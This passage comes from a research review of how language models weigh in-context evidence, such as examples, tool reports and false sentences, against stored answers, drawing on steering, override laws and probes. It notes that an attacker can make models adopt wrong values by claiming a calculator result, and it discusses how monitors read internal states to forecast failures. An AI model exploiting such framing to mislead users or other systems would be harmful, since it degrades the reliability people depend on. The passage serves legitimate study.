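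The models' updates were also too large. Igoe and colleagues compared each change in log-odds with the change that the true outcomes justified. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the justified change was only 0.13 times the actual change. At that ratio, a model that moves from 50 to 90 percent should, on average, have moved only to 57 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also overreacted, but less.

### How many examples it takes to change the answer

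Examples in a prompt can also act as evidence. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they would make certain statements. Before each question, the prompt included up to 128 examples answered in the voice of a persona, such as a psychopath or someone who believes that life has no meaning. The examples supported the persona's answers, which usually contradicted the models' stored answers.

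The researchers also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. They took the average difference between a layer's activations for answers that fit the persona and for answers that did not, and added it at varying strengths. Their theory treats the examples as evidence and the steering as a change to the prior:

log-odds of the persona's answer = b + am + γN^(1−α)

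N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The constant b is the prior log-odds, which serve as a starting point, and a sets the effect of steering. γ scales the effect of the examples, and α makes each new example add less than the last. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the first 16 examples add 4 to the log-odds, but the next 16 add only 1.7. Unlike the total in a leaky accumulator, this total grows without limit.

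Without steering, the log-odds reach zero when γN^(1−α) equals −b, so the tipping point between the two answers is

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

If b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, then N* = 4², or 16 examples. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds lowers the tipping point to 3², or 9. Making each example a third more persuasive, with γ = 1.33, has the same effect on the tipping point but not on the rest of the curve:

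| Probability of the persona's answer after | 0 examples | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Prior shifted by 1 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Examples a third stronger | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Varying the number of examples can distinguish a shifted starting point from a changed drift, which a single final answer can't do. A shifted starting point (the prior) changes the log-odds by the same amount regardless of the number of examples, while the effect of stronger examples (a higher drift) grows as examples are added.

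The formula fitted Llama-3.1-8B closely. For each persona, Bigelow and colleagues estimated four parameters from combinations of 29 steering strengths and 25 example counts. On held-out steering strengths, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The correlation for tipping points was 0.97. Results were similar for Gemma-2-9B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but the tipping-point correlation for Qwen-2.5-7B was slightly lower, at 0.91. For personas to which the models already assigned a high probability, such as an interest in science, the overall correlation was 0.87.

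These tests are weaker evidence about new prompts than the correlations make them seem. The researchers held out steering strengths, but the fit included prompts of every length. A stricter test would estimate the parameters from short prompts and predict the tipping point in longer ones. Each probability was also an average over 100 randomly chosen sets of examples and questions. If half of those prompts switched answers at 4 examples and half at 36, the average could cross 50 percent in between, where no individual prompt switched.

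The formula also failed under very strong steering, when the answers drifted toward a 50–50 split regardless of the number of examples in the prompt. Steering had no clear effect in at least one other model, Phi-4-mini. Within these limits, the results support the idea that the effects of examples and steering add in log-odds, at least on average.

### Inference or copying

A smooth rise followed by a tipping point doesn't show that a model infers anything. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) studied a task that a model might do by simple copying instead. They arranged 16 unrelated words in a grid or a ring and gave Llama-3.1-8B the words visited on a random walk from neighbor to neighbor. After enough steps, the model predicted a valid neighbor of the current word. It might have inferred the layout, or it might have found earlier occurrences of the current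 word and copied what came next, which attention heads known as induction heads can do. Kowalyshyn and colleagues cite a 2026 blog post by Arditi that argues for copying.

They fitted the same tipping-point formula to the grid and the ring, with separate parameters for each. The fitted model started with a stronger bias against the grid, which takes more information to describe because it has 24 connections and the ring has 16. They interpret this as a preference for simpler structures, which copying would not produce. But a model that copies might also learn the ring faster, because the walk provides more examples of each connection to copy. A 240-step walk crosses each connection an average of 15 times on the ring and 10 times on the grid.

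In prompts that mixed walks from both layouts, the grid's tipping point came later as the share of ring text increased. This doesn't rule out copying either, because prompts with a larger share of ring text contain fewer grid steps.

Plots of the model's internal states are better evidence for inference. When the prompt mixed the two layouts equally, both shapes appeared in separate directions of the residual stream. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying would produce a single blend. But their numerical measure of whether neighboring words have similar vectors doesn't support inference. It rose from 0.79 to 0.83 as the prompt got longer, and lower values mean a closer match to the layout.

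They also transferred the vector at the last position from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, or the reverse. This recovered 86 percent of the original preference between layouts at layer 26 and 99 percent at layer 30. The transfer even favored neighbors whose connection had not appeared in the receiving prompt. But those connections could have appeared in the prompt that supplied the vector, and a vector from a late layer already contains much of the next prediction. So the model could have copied the word from that prompt before the transfer.

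Steering is less open to this objection because it adds the same average difference between layouts to every prompt. It recovered 45 percent of the preference, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. It worked much less well for individual connections the prompt had not shown. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the layout operate together. That is plausible, but the evidence is stronger for a shared signal about the layout than for the model inferring unseen connections. The tipping-point formula can describe either process.

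### Reasoning length and human decision time

The length of a reasoning model's output could serve as its response time. According to MIT News, researchers led by Evelina Fedorenko found that the kinds of problems that take people longest also require the most processing from reasoning models. Several later studies compared individual problems instead of kinds of problems. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. Longer problems took people more time, partly because they had more to read. After the study corrected for this, the number of reasoning tokens that GPT-OSS-120B wrote was still clearly related to human response times.

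The relationship doesn't always hold. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), a study of made-up words, found a positive relationship for OpenAI's o4-mini but no general one across the reasoning models it tested. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cautions that a correlation does not show that people and models use the same procedure.

A correlation could arise because hard problems require more steps. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that when numbers appear as digits, people take longer over sums that require carrying, and GPT-OSS-120B also writes more for these sums. Carrying adds a step to the calculation. In the diffusion model, by contrast, hard decisions take longer because the evidence is weak.

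The letter task separates these two explanations because the researchers could change the number of letters and the size of the majority independently. In all seven models, reasoning length grew markedly with the number of letters. It shrank only weakly as the majority became clearer.

By contrast, a sequential test that stops when it is 95 percent sure needs a lead of 8 when the split is 60 to 40, as in the example with the red balls, and reaches it after 37 letters on average. At 55 to 45, it needs a lead of 15, which takes about 136 letters. The number of letters available doesn't affect these averages unless the sequence ends too soon. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since they had already seen the whole sequence and could get the exact answer by counting every letter. But it shows that the length of their reasoning mainly reflected how many letters there were to count.

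The button game also shows that more reasoning doesn't always mean better use of evidence. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens when choosing which button to press and 2,000 to 5,000 when naming the biased one. Yet across the eight models, high effort helped far more with naming the biased button than with choosing which to press.

Reasoning can also continue after the decision. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracks the predicted answer as a model writes and counts the tokens that come after that answer stops changing. The full length of a reasoning text is therefore a poor substitute for a person's response time, which ends with the response. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) notes that longer reasoning is not consistently more accurate. In the diffusion model, slower responses are not consistently more accurate either when items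 differ in difficulty.

Reasoning length therefore resembles human decision time only loosely. Both often increase with difficulty, but in the letter task, reasoning length is more closely related to the number of items to process than to the strength of the evidence. Interrupting the reasoning at intervals and asking for an answer would give a better comparison. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) uses such answers to define the drift of written reasoning as the expected change per step in the probability that the current answer is correct. If that probability is 0.60 now and is expected to fall to 0.55 after another paragraph, the drift is −0.05, and the model would do better to stop.

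## Predicting when context overrides the stored answer

The tipping-point formula for personas describes an average over many prompts with many examples. Kawada and Kellis propose a law that predicts how far a single piece of evidence, such as a calculator's report or a sentence from the user, will move the margin between the answer it supports and a rival answer.

### Prior weight and evidence tilt

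The law has two parameters:

final margin = prior weight × earlier margin + evidence tilt

The earlier and final margins are positive when the answer proposed by the passage leads. Suppose Springfield leads Chicago by 4 when the prompt contains only the question, so the earlier margin for Chicago is −4. A passage naming Chicago then adds a tilt of 2 toward it. If the model's prior weight is 0.4, the final margin is 0.4 × (−4) + 2 = 0.4, and the model answers Chicago under greedy decoding. If the prior weight is 1, the final margin is −4 + 2 = −2, and the model still answers Springfield.

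A Bayesian has a prior weight of 1 because Bayes' rule adds new evidence to the prior log-odds without shrinking them. In the example with a weight of 0.4, the margin moves by 4.4, of which 2 comes from the tilt and 2.4 from shrinking the stored answer's lead. In general, a passage overrides any lead smaller than its tilt divided by the prior weight. That limit is 5 in the example and 2 for a Bayesian.

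A weight below one has the same effect on existing preferences as a higher temperature. A weight of 0.4 would shrink a lead of 5 for Springfield over Peoria to 2, even though the passage doesn't mention Peoria. The tilt, by contrast, is supposed to affect only the answer the passage proposes.

The law is testable because it applies one prior weight to every proposed answer in a given kind of task.

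### How large the weights are

Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials on twelve open models of about 3 to 70 billion parameters. The questions covered arithmetic, word problems, linear equations, logical constraints, physics, molecular biology, quantum mechanics and genetics. The most detailed results come from the arithmetic test, which nine of the models took. They had to reply with a number and no working.

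For each sum, Kawada and Kellis first recorded the probability of several possible answers without any evidence. For 4 × 28 + 15, these included the correct answer, 127, and wrong ones such as 128, 137 and 138. They then proposed each value in a separate prompt and measured how far it led or trailed 127. Suppose that without evidence, 137 trails 127 by 4 and 138 trails it by 9, a difference of 5. If 137 leads 127 by 10 when a calculator reports 137, and 138 leads 127 by 8 when a calculator reports 138, the difference falls to 2. The prior weight is the second difference divided by the first, 2/5, or 0.4.

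The relationship between earlier and final margins was close to a straight line. Every model had a weight well below one, and the weight was lower when the value arrived as a tool's output than when a user stated it:

| Model | All arithmetic prompts | User's sentence | Tool report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
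| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Gemma-4-E4B's initial preference between two numbers had no effect (a weight of zero) on how readily it accepted a tool's report of either one.

A weight measured in one domain doesn't carry over to another. Llama-3.3-70B had a weight of 0.64 on arithmetic but 0.17 on logical constraints. Weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 across word problems, logical constraints and a set of physics questions. In one family of quantum mechanics problems, some weights for tool reports were close to zero or slightly negative.

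The tilts in arithmetic were far larger than the 2 in the example. The median tilt toward the proposed value was between 7 and 36, depending on the model and on whether a user or a tool supplied it. A large tilt can be reasonable when there are many possible answers, because a mistaken source would be unlikely to hit on this particular number. For a source whose errors are spread evenly over all the wrong answers, a Bayesian's tilt would be

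tilt = log(chance of being right / chance of being wrong) + log(number of wrong answers)

A source that is right 90 percent of the time, with 900 possible wrong answers, justifies a tilt of 2.2 + 6.8 = 9. A tilt of 35 would be justified only if the source were right more than a trillion times for every error.

All nine models also adopted wrong values more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" instead of "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of 18 percentage points. The models cannot verify that the user used a calculator, so an attacker could get the same effect by writing the same words.

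The evidence also raised support for values near the proposed answer, typically by 1 to 3 units, and in some cases raised support for the true answer by more than that. The law assumes that the evidence affects only the proposed answer, so it predicts the margin between that answer and the true one more reliably than the probabilities of all possible answers.

### Errors the model already favors

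If a model's initial support for an answer affects its final choice, an outside source should be most persuasive when it repeats a mistake the model tends to make. Kawada and Kellis tested this by comparing each model's most common wrong answer to a question with other wrong answers of similar size. Gemma-4-31B adopted its most common wrong answer 65 percent of the time and the other wrong answers 6 percent of the time. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models adopted their most common wrong answers 99 percent of the time and the others about 65 percent of the time.

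Many of these adoptions were not overrides, because the model already favored the answer in the report. On 77 to 96 percent of the questions tested, depending on the model, the common error had more support than the correct answer before any evidence arrived.

The comparison also shows why a tool's error rate is a poor guide to the harm it causes. Two tools with the same error rate can have very different effects if one of them makes the same mistakes as the model. Shared mistakes could easily occur when one language model checks another that learned from similar data.

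### How reliable a source has to be

The benefit of consulting a source also depends on how well the model would do alone. Kawada and Kellis calculate the minimum reliability at which a source improves accuracy, which they call the reliability frontier:

minimum reliability = (accuracy alone − accuracy with a wrong proposal) / (accuracy with a correct proposal − accuracy with a wrong proposal)

Suppose a model is right 50 percent of the time alone, 95 percent when given a correct proposal and 20 percent when given a wrong one. A source of proposals then improves the model's accuracy if the source is right more than 30/75, or 40 percent, of the time. For a stronger model with corresponding accuracies of 80, 98 and 30 percent, the source has to be right more than about 74 percent of the time.

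In the experiments, even wrong proposals could help on questions that a model almost never solved. A proposed value that was off by one raised accuracy on these questions from 0.4 to 15.6 percent, presumably because it brought the model close to the right number. On questions that the model solved 76 percent of the time on its own, the same kind of error lowered accuracy to 22 percent. Whether a model should consult a tool therefore depends on the question as well as the tool.

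Kawada and Kellis also used the frontier to test their account on evidence that they had not used to fit it. They estimated how support, source and other factors affect adoption from all the wrong proposals except those that were off by one. They then predicted how often each model would adopt the ones they had left out:

| Model | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 32% |
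| Llama-3.1-70B | 49% | 43% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49% | 42% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 57% | 32% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 79% |
| Qwen3-14B | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60% | 37% |

The predicted frontier was within about 0.06 of the measured one in six models, but it was off by 0.20 to 0.30 in the other three. The predictions were too high in eight of the nine models, so the errors are unlikely to be random. For some models, a slightly different kind of wrong answer was enough to make the forecast inaccurate, even with thousands of similar questions to learn from.

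### Adopting an answer after rejecting it

Kawada and Kellis tested whether models resist a wrong proposal when they are able to tell that it is wrong. They used logic puzzles in which a model has to set each variable to true or false so that every condition holds. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one is easy because the model can go through the conditions one by one. When asked to solve a puzzle with a prompt that contained an invalid proposed solution, all twelve models adopted it 93 to 100 percent of the time. But when asked only to check the same proposals, eleven of the models rejected at least 90 percent of them. Qwen3-32B adopted every invalid proposal when solving the puzzles, even though it rejected all of them when checking.

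The models may be more consistent than this comparison suggests. When checking solutions, they could write out their working, but the puzzle prompt required an answer with no explanation. When the checking prompt also required an immediate verdict on the whole solution, ten of the twelve models did no better than chance at telling valid solutions from invalid ones. The models may therefore have adopted the proposals because they had no opportunity to check them. They also rarely had a good stored answer for the context to override. Ministral-3B, for example, solved only 2.6 percent of the puzzles by itself.

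The results from physics and biology are harder to explain in this way, because some of those prompts let models write out their reasoning. In 13 of 18 combinations of model and task where the comparison was informative, models adopted more than 80 percent of the wrong answers that they had rejected as checkers. But ten of the twelve models barely reasoned, writing a median of at most 33 tokens when the limit was 4,096. Gemma-4-31B reasoned at length on some circuit and gene questions. It adopted wrong answers 45 percent of the time in the third of trials with the least reasoning and 21 percent in the third with the most.

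In arithmetic, among values with equal initial support, those that a model judged more likely to be correct usually produced a larger shift. When the user stated the value in the prompt, the shift grew by between 0.23 and 0.57 for each extra unit of log-odds in the model's verdict.

### Certainty about the stored fact

If initial support matters, false statements should override facts about famous subjects less often than facts about obscure ones. Jeripity Venkata found this pattern mainly when a model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation. When only a false sentence came before the question, four of the five models accepted it almost every time, however famous the subject was.

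The table compares the 150 most obscure subjects with the 150 most famous ones. The last column gives the odds ratio for each 2.7-fold increase in Wikipedia page views (one unit on the natural logarithm scale). A ratio of 0.68 means the odds of accepting the false answer fall by 32 percent.

| | False sentence only: obscure | False sentence only: famous | After the model's own answer: obscure | After the model's own answer: famous | Odds ratio after own answer |
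|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 0.68 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 0.64 |

For Claude, a hundredfold increase in page views cuts the odds of an override to about a sixth. Gemini's ratio is unreliable because the effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis counted hedged answers as a separate outcome.

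Jeripity Venkata concludes that the two situations are different regimes, with the quality of the passage mattering most in the first and how well the model knows the fact mattering most in the second. But the law of Kawada and Kellis could produce both patterns without any change of regime. Suppose the prior weight is 0.4, the false sentence has a tilt of 10, and the false answer trails by 2 for an obscure fact and by 8 for a famous one. The final margins are 9.2 and 6.8, so the sentence overrides both stored answers. If the model's own earlier answer in the conversation lowers each margin by 8, they become 1.2 and −1.2, and the sentence overrides only the obscure fact. Fame lowers the margin by 2.4 in both cases, but it changes the answer only when the margin is close to zero. Jeripity Venkata did not measure margins, so his results can't show which explanation is right.

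Llama is an exception because fame mattered even when it was given only the false sentence. Part of the reason may be that some false answers were absurd, such as one naming an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the US politician Rand Paul. The law would represent this absurdity as a very low earlier margin for the context answer. But Llama also kept its correct answers more often than its wrong ones. When the prompt included its previous answer in the same message as the false sentence, Llama accepted the false answer in 57 percent of cases where it had been right and 83 percent where it had been wrong.

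The effect of fame also appeared when models were instructed to rely on their own knowledge. Claude then accepted false answers for 12 percent of obscure subjects and none of the famous ones, while Llama accepted them for 56 percent of obscure subjects and 27 percent of famous ones. When instructed to use only the document, all five models followed it in almost every case.

Page views are only a rough substitute for the earlier margin. For example, a well-known false answer could start with more support, but the regression did not control for how famous the false answer was. Jeripity Venkata also tested whether facts about subjects with frequently edited Wikidata entries were easier to override, and found no effect.

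### Reliance on word frequency

A model can also lean toward an answer simply because it is a common word. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, measured how this tendency changes as a model reads more text. They looked for a single direction in the vectors that turn a model's final state into logits, such that moving along it raises each token's score in line with its frequency in training data. They found one in all the model families they tested: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia. The position of the final state along this direction shows how strongly frequency affects the next prediction:

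probability of a token ∝ (frequency of the token)^exponent × contribution of the context

An exponent of 1 gives frequency its full weight, an exponent of 0 removes its influence, and a negative exponent favors rare tokens. Suppose "Chicago" is ten times as common as "Springfield" in the training data. Frequency adds 0.5 × log 10, or 1.15, to Chicago's margin with an exponent of 0.5, but only 0.23 with an exponent of 0.1. A high exponent could therefore give a famous city an initial advantage.

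In 200 passages from Wikipedia, the exponent started high, fell quickly over the early tokens, and then leveled off. Larger models generally ended with lower exponents, and Llama-3.1-70B's became slightly negative. The decline depends on more than the number of tokens. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the words of the passages, the exponent stayed high throughout. When they switched to an unrelated passage after 100 or 200 tokens, the exponent jumped back up and then fell again.

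They interpret this as Bayesian updating in which the model gives less weight to its prior when the context is informative. The formula resembles the law of Kawada and Kellis, since both raise a prior to a power that is usually less than one. But the priors are different, because word frequency doesn't indicate which city is the capital of Illinois, and a model could stop favoring common words while still strongly favoring Springfield. The formula also doesn't establish that the model is Bayesian, because any final state can be split into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder. Changing the exponent directly gives stronger evidence that the direction matters. Reducing the exponent improved a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's performance on school mathematics problems, and increasing it made performance worse.

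### The law as a leaky accumulator

The law can be interpreted in accumulator terms, although Kawada and Kellis do not fit an accumulator model. Under this interpretation, the earlier margin corresponds to the starting point, the tilt to the drift's total contribution, and a prior weight below one to leak.

Suppose an accumulator loses a fixed share of its total at each step and gains the same input each time. After n steps, its parameters correspond to the law as follows:

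prior weight = (1 − leak)ⁿ

evidence tilt = input × (1 − prior weight) / leak

With a leak of 0.2, the fraction of the starting point left after four steps (the prior weight) is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. An input of 0.68 per step then adds up to a tilt of 2. Without leak, the prior weight is 1 and the tilt is the input multiplied by the number of steps.

The law says nothing about how the margin gets from its earlier to its final value, so it has no time course. These three invented processes all turn a margin of −4 into 0.4, with a prior weight of 0.4 and a tilt of 2:

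| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady leak and steady evidence | −2.5 | −1.3 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Full recall, then one late change | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 | 0.4 |
| Weakened recall, then late evidence | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 | 0.4 |

Only the first is a leaky accumulator. In the third, the stored answer never builds its full lead, as might happen if the passage suppresses recall early in the network. The experiments with pictured and named celebrities suggest that this sometimes happens. A low prior weight is therefore consistent with leak but not evidence for it.

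The weights also depend on the source of the evidence. In an accumulator with a fixed leak, the same share of the starting point should remain after a tool report as after a user's sentence. The shares differ greatly, so either the source would have to change the leak as well as the drift, or leak is the wrong explanation.

### Two messages in succession

Translating the law into an accumulator gives a prediction about order. If each message reduces the margin left by the one before, later messages should count more. Suppose Springfield leads by 4, and the model receives one message for Chicago and one for Springfield, each with a tilt of 3:

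| | Before the messages | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior weight 0.4, Chicago first | −4.0 | 1.4 | −2.4 |
| Prior weight 0.4, Springfield first | −4.0 | −4.6 | 1.2 |
| Prior weight 1, Chicago first | −4.0 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| Prior weight 1, Springfield first | −4.0 | −7.0 | −4.0 |

With a weight of 0.4, the later message decides the answer, whereas for a Bayesian with independent messages the order makes no difference. The law also predicts that a second message favoring Chicago adds less than the first. If the margin starts at −4, the first would move it by 5.4 and the second by only 2.2.

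Kawada and Kellis tested both predictions in arithmetic by combining a user's sentence with a tool report. Later messages had more influence in all nine models, much as late letters did when models counted without reasoning. But the effect was generally much smaller than the law predicts. Reversing the two messages should have changed the final margin by 0.47 to 0.91 per unit of difference between their effects, but it changed the margin by only 0.08 to 0.44. Llama-3.3-70B came close to its prediction (0.44 against 0.47), while Qwen3-32B was far off (0.08 against 0.91).

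The prediction about diminishing effects did better. The combined effect of both messages fell short of the sum of their separate effects by 0.39 to 0.71 for each unit that the first message moved the margin. The predicted range was 0.47 to 0.91. Kawada and Kellis also found that the margin after the first message predicted the effect of the second much better than the margin before either message did, as expected if the second message updates the result of the first. But a ceiling on the margin would produce both patterns. If almost any combination of messages brings the margin to about 20, a first message that moves it to 18 leaves little for the second to add.

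The effect of repeating a tool report is evidence against the simple version of the law. For Llama-3.1-8B, one report moved the margin by an average of 15.5. The law predicts that eight identical reports would move it by about 26, but they moved it by only 14.9. Ignoring repeats is sensible, but it requires the model to compare a new message with earlier ones, which an accumulator that only adds up inputs can't do. The weak order effects are also evidence against such an accumulator, and would be expected if the model rereads both messages when it answers.

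### Where the proposed answer takes control

The law describes only the output, but Kawada and Kellis also traced how a proposed number influences the answer inside the network. They compared prompts that proposed a model's own common error with prompts that proposed a different wrong value. Then they transferred vectors from the second kind of prompt into the first, either at the proposed number or where the answer appears.

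The transfer mattered most at the proposed number in early layers and at the answer in later layers. The two effects were equal at about layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 29 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, roughly 80 percent of the way through both networks. Blocking attention to the proposed number in Llama's layers 20 to 28 lowered the common error's log probability by 1.43, while blocking attention to random words in the question had almost no effect. In seven models, blocking attention in a similar range of layers removed 39 to 71 percent of the increase in adoption that the proposal had caused.

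When the prompt attributed the same number to an unrelated problem, Llama gave it as the answer 33 percent of the time instead of 86 percent, so merely mentioning the number did not have the same effect. The network therefore seems to treat the number as a candidate answer to this question before promoting it.

Showing Llama a wrong number it often gives improved that number's rank about a thousandfold compared with showing a different value, while the correct answer's rank changed little. This fits the law's assumption that the tilt acts mainly on the proposed answer. It also suggests that suppression by attention heads matters less here than in the prompts where GPT-2 copies a false company name.

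Information that a proposal is wrong can be present in the network without affecting the answer. Simple classifiers could detect from the internal states of both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B whether a proposed value had the right last digit. Pushing the internal state along the corresponding direction raised Gemma's adoption of proposed values from 37 to 53 percent over the range of strengths tested. The same intervention had almost no effect on Llama, although the classifier worked better on that model. A forecast based only on what researchers can read from a model's internal state could therefore overestimate how well the model will resist errors.

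The late handoff gives a rough idea of timing, which the law does not, but it doesn't show whether the margin moves gradually. The curves for Llama average over 108 questions, so abrupt changes at different layers could look smooth. Transferring vectors at the answer position reversed the preference on only 19 percent of the questions at any layer, so the curves mostly describe changes in how strongly the model prefers one answer.

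### No accumulator model fitted to overrides across layers

A diffusion or race model fitted to the margin's path across layers could supply the missing time course. No published study appears to have fitted one and used it to predict overrides, though one may exist in this fast-growing literature. Hu and colleagues fitted no accumulator model to the paths they measured, and Sarfati and colleagues' diffusion equation does not track the margin. Kawada and Kellis come closest to predicting overrides, but they estimate the prior weight and the tilt from the language model's output, without using the path across layers.

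## Whether such models could forecast failures before deployment

Suppose a company wants to release a model that answers questions using web pages. Some pages will be wrong, and the company wants to know in advance how often they will override a correct answer stored in the model. An accumulator model fitted to the company's own tests might predict this rate. But it would have to beat simpler methods, several of which already work fairly well without assuming that evidence accumulates.

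### Warnings, forecasts and diagnoses

Predicting failures can mean three tasks. A warning estimates the chance of an error on one prompt before the answer appears. For example, after the model reads the question about Illinois and a page that names Chicago, a monitor checks its internal state for signs that it will say Chicago. A forecast estimates how often errors will occur under untested conditions, such as more convincing pages or questions about medicine. A diagnosis explains an error after it has happened.

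Only a forecast can help a company decide whether to release a model. A monitor can't warn of a failure until it receives the actual prompt, so its warnings come after release. The company can build the monitor before release, but it would then have to forecast how well the monitor will work on unfamiliar prompts.

Some forecasts of failure rates already exist. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce an undesirable behavior, such as help with making dangerous chemicals. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, so they could predict risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method does not extrapolate to passages more persuasive than any in the test.

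### Forecasting the effect of a hint

The closest thing to a forecast of overrides comes from Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*. They gave three small reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (B)", and attributed other hints to a friend or a professor. The models could reason before answering. The researchers describe a hint's effect on the log-odds of the suggested answer as a sum:

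shift = strength of the source + susceptibility of that answer to hints

Suppose a dog's hint moves the log-odds by 1.5 on average and a professor's by 2.5. If the dog's hint moves one answer by 2.0, that answer is 0.5 more susceptible than average, so the professor's hint should move it by 3.0.

To test this, Guo and colleagues withheld the results for one source on each question and predicted them from the other two sources. They measured the error as the divergence between the predicted and actual answer probabilities, where zero is a perfect match. The error was 0.015 for Qwen, 0.026 for Gemma and 0.027 for SmolLM3. When they instead assumed that a source has the same effect on every question, the errors were 0.057, 0.109 and 0.076, respectively.

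This predicts new combinations of questions and sources, but not entirely new questions or sources. The researchers had already tested each question with other hints, and each source on other questions. A source's stated reliability would not have been enough to estimate its strength. Qwen and Gemma moved toward the suggested answer even when the prompt said the source was never right, or was right 25 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

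The results also conflict with the low prior weights Kawada and Kellis found. In the models Guo and colleagues tested, the earlier log-odds kept nearly their full influence, with a weight between 0.9 and 1.1. The arithmetic models, which had to answer without working, had weights from 0.20 to 0.65. The difference could come from the models, the chance to reason, the answer format or the estimation method. Guo and colleagues compared different questions, while Kawada and Kellis compared wrong answers to the same question. Whatever the cause, a developer who measured the weight in one of these settings and used it in the other would badly misjudge how much a strong stored answer protects against an override.

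### Reading the chosen source from the residual stream

A probe can predict an override without any theory of how the two answers compete. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, trained probes on Llama 3 8B at the last position of the prompt, before the first word of the answer. One probe distinguished passages that contradicted the stored answer from passages that supported it, reaching about 90 percent accuracy and working best around layer 14. Another predicted whether the model would give the stored answer or the context answer, and improved up to layer 16. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model detects the conflict before it selects a source.

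Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided conflicts when training their probes, reasoning that a probe trained on conflicts might learn how a model resolves them rather than where an answer comes from. In half of their design, they removed a name from a Wikipedia passage when the model already knew it, so the model had to rely on memory. In the other half, they left in a name the model didn't know.

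The best probes reached a macro-F1 of 0.92 to 0.93 at the first generated token and 0.95 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Macro-F1 gives both sources equal weight, and a perfect score is 1. Classifiers that saw only the passage's text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so wording alone explains part of the probes' success but not most of it. Answering from the wrong source raised error rates by up to 70 percent, although using the right source did not guarantee a correct answer.

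Timing is a more serious problem in *Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026). Assefa and Cho gave Qwen 0.8B two documents with incompatible answers, such as 1922 and 1985 for the year Ireland became independent. They averaged the residual stream over answers taken from each document and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. A state's position along this direction showed which document the answer came from.

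Such results are usually reported as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen case of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The direction reached an AUROC of 0.994 on new questions in Qwen and 0.98 in Gemma 3 1B. It still tracked the chosen document when the two documents switched places. Adding the direction to Qwen's residual stream raised the share of answers from the second document from 51.5 to 74.7 percent, and subtracting it lowered the share to 32.2 percent. A random direction had almost no effect. In Gemma, steering changed the source in only 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random direction.

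These high scores come from the tokens around the answer. Qwen's readout was much weaker at the end of the prompt, so the near-perfect figure does not apply to predictions made before the model answers. The conflict was also between two documents, and in most cases the model could recall neither answer without them. Still, the signal could reveal a choice that the user would otherwise miss, since Qwen pointed out the conflict only 35 percent of the time even when the prompt asked it to.

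### Predicting whether the answer will be correct

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly before it began to answer. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question in six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged these states separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and incorrectly, then scored new questions by projecting their states onto the difference between the two averages.

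They trained this probe on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested it on other kinds of questions as well. The table compares it with a classifier that saw only a numerical summary of the question's text, and with the confidence that the model stated when asked. Each cell gives the range of AUROC across the six models:

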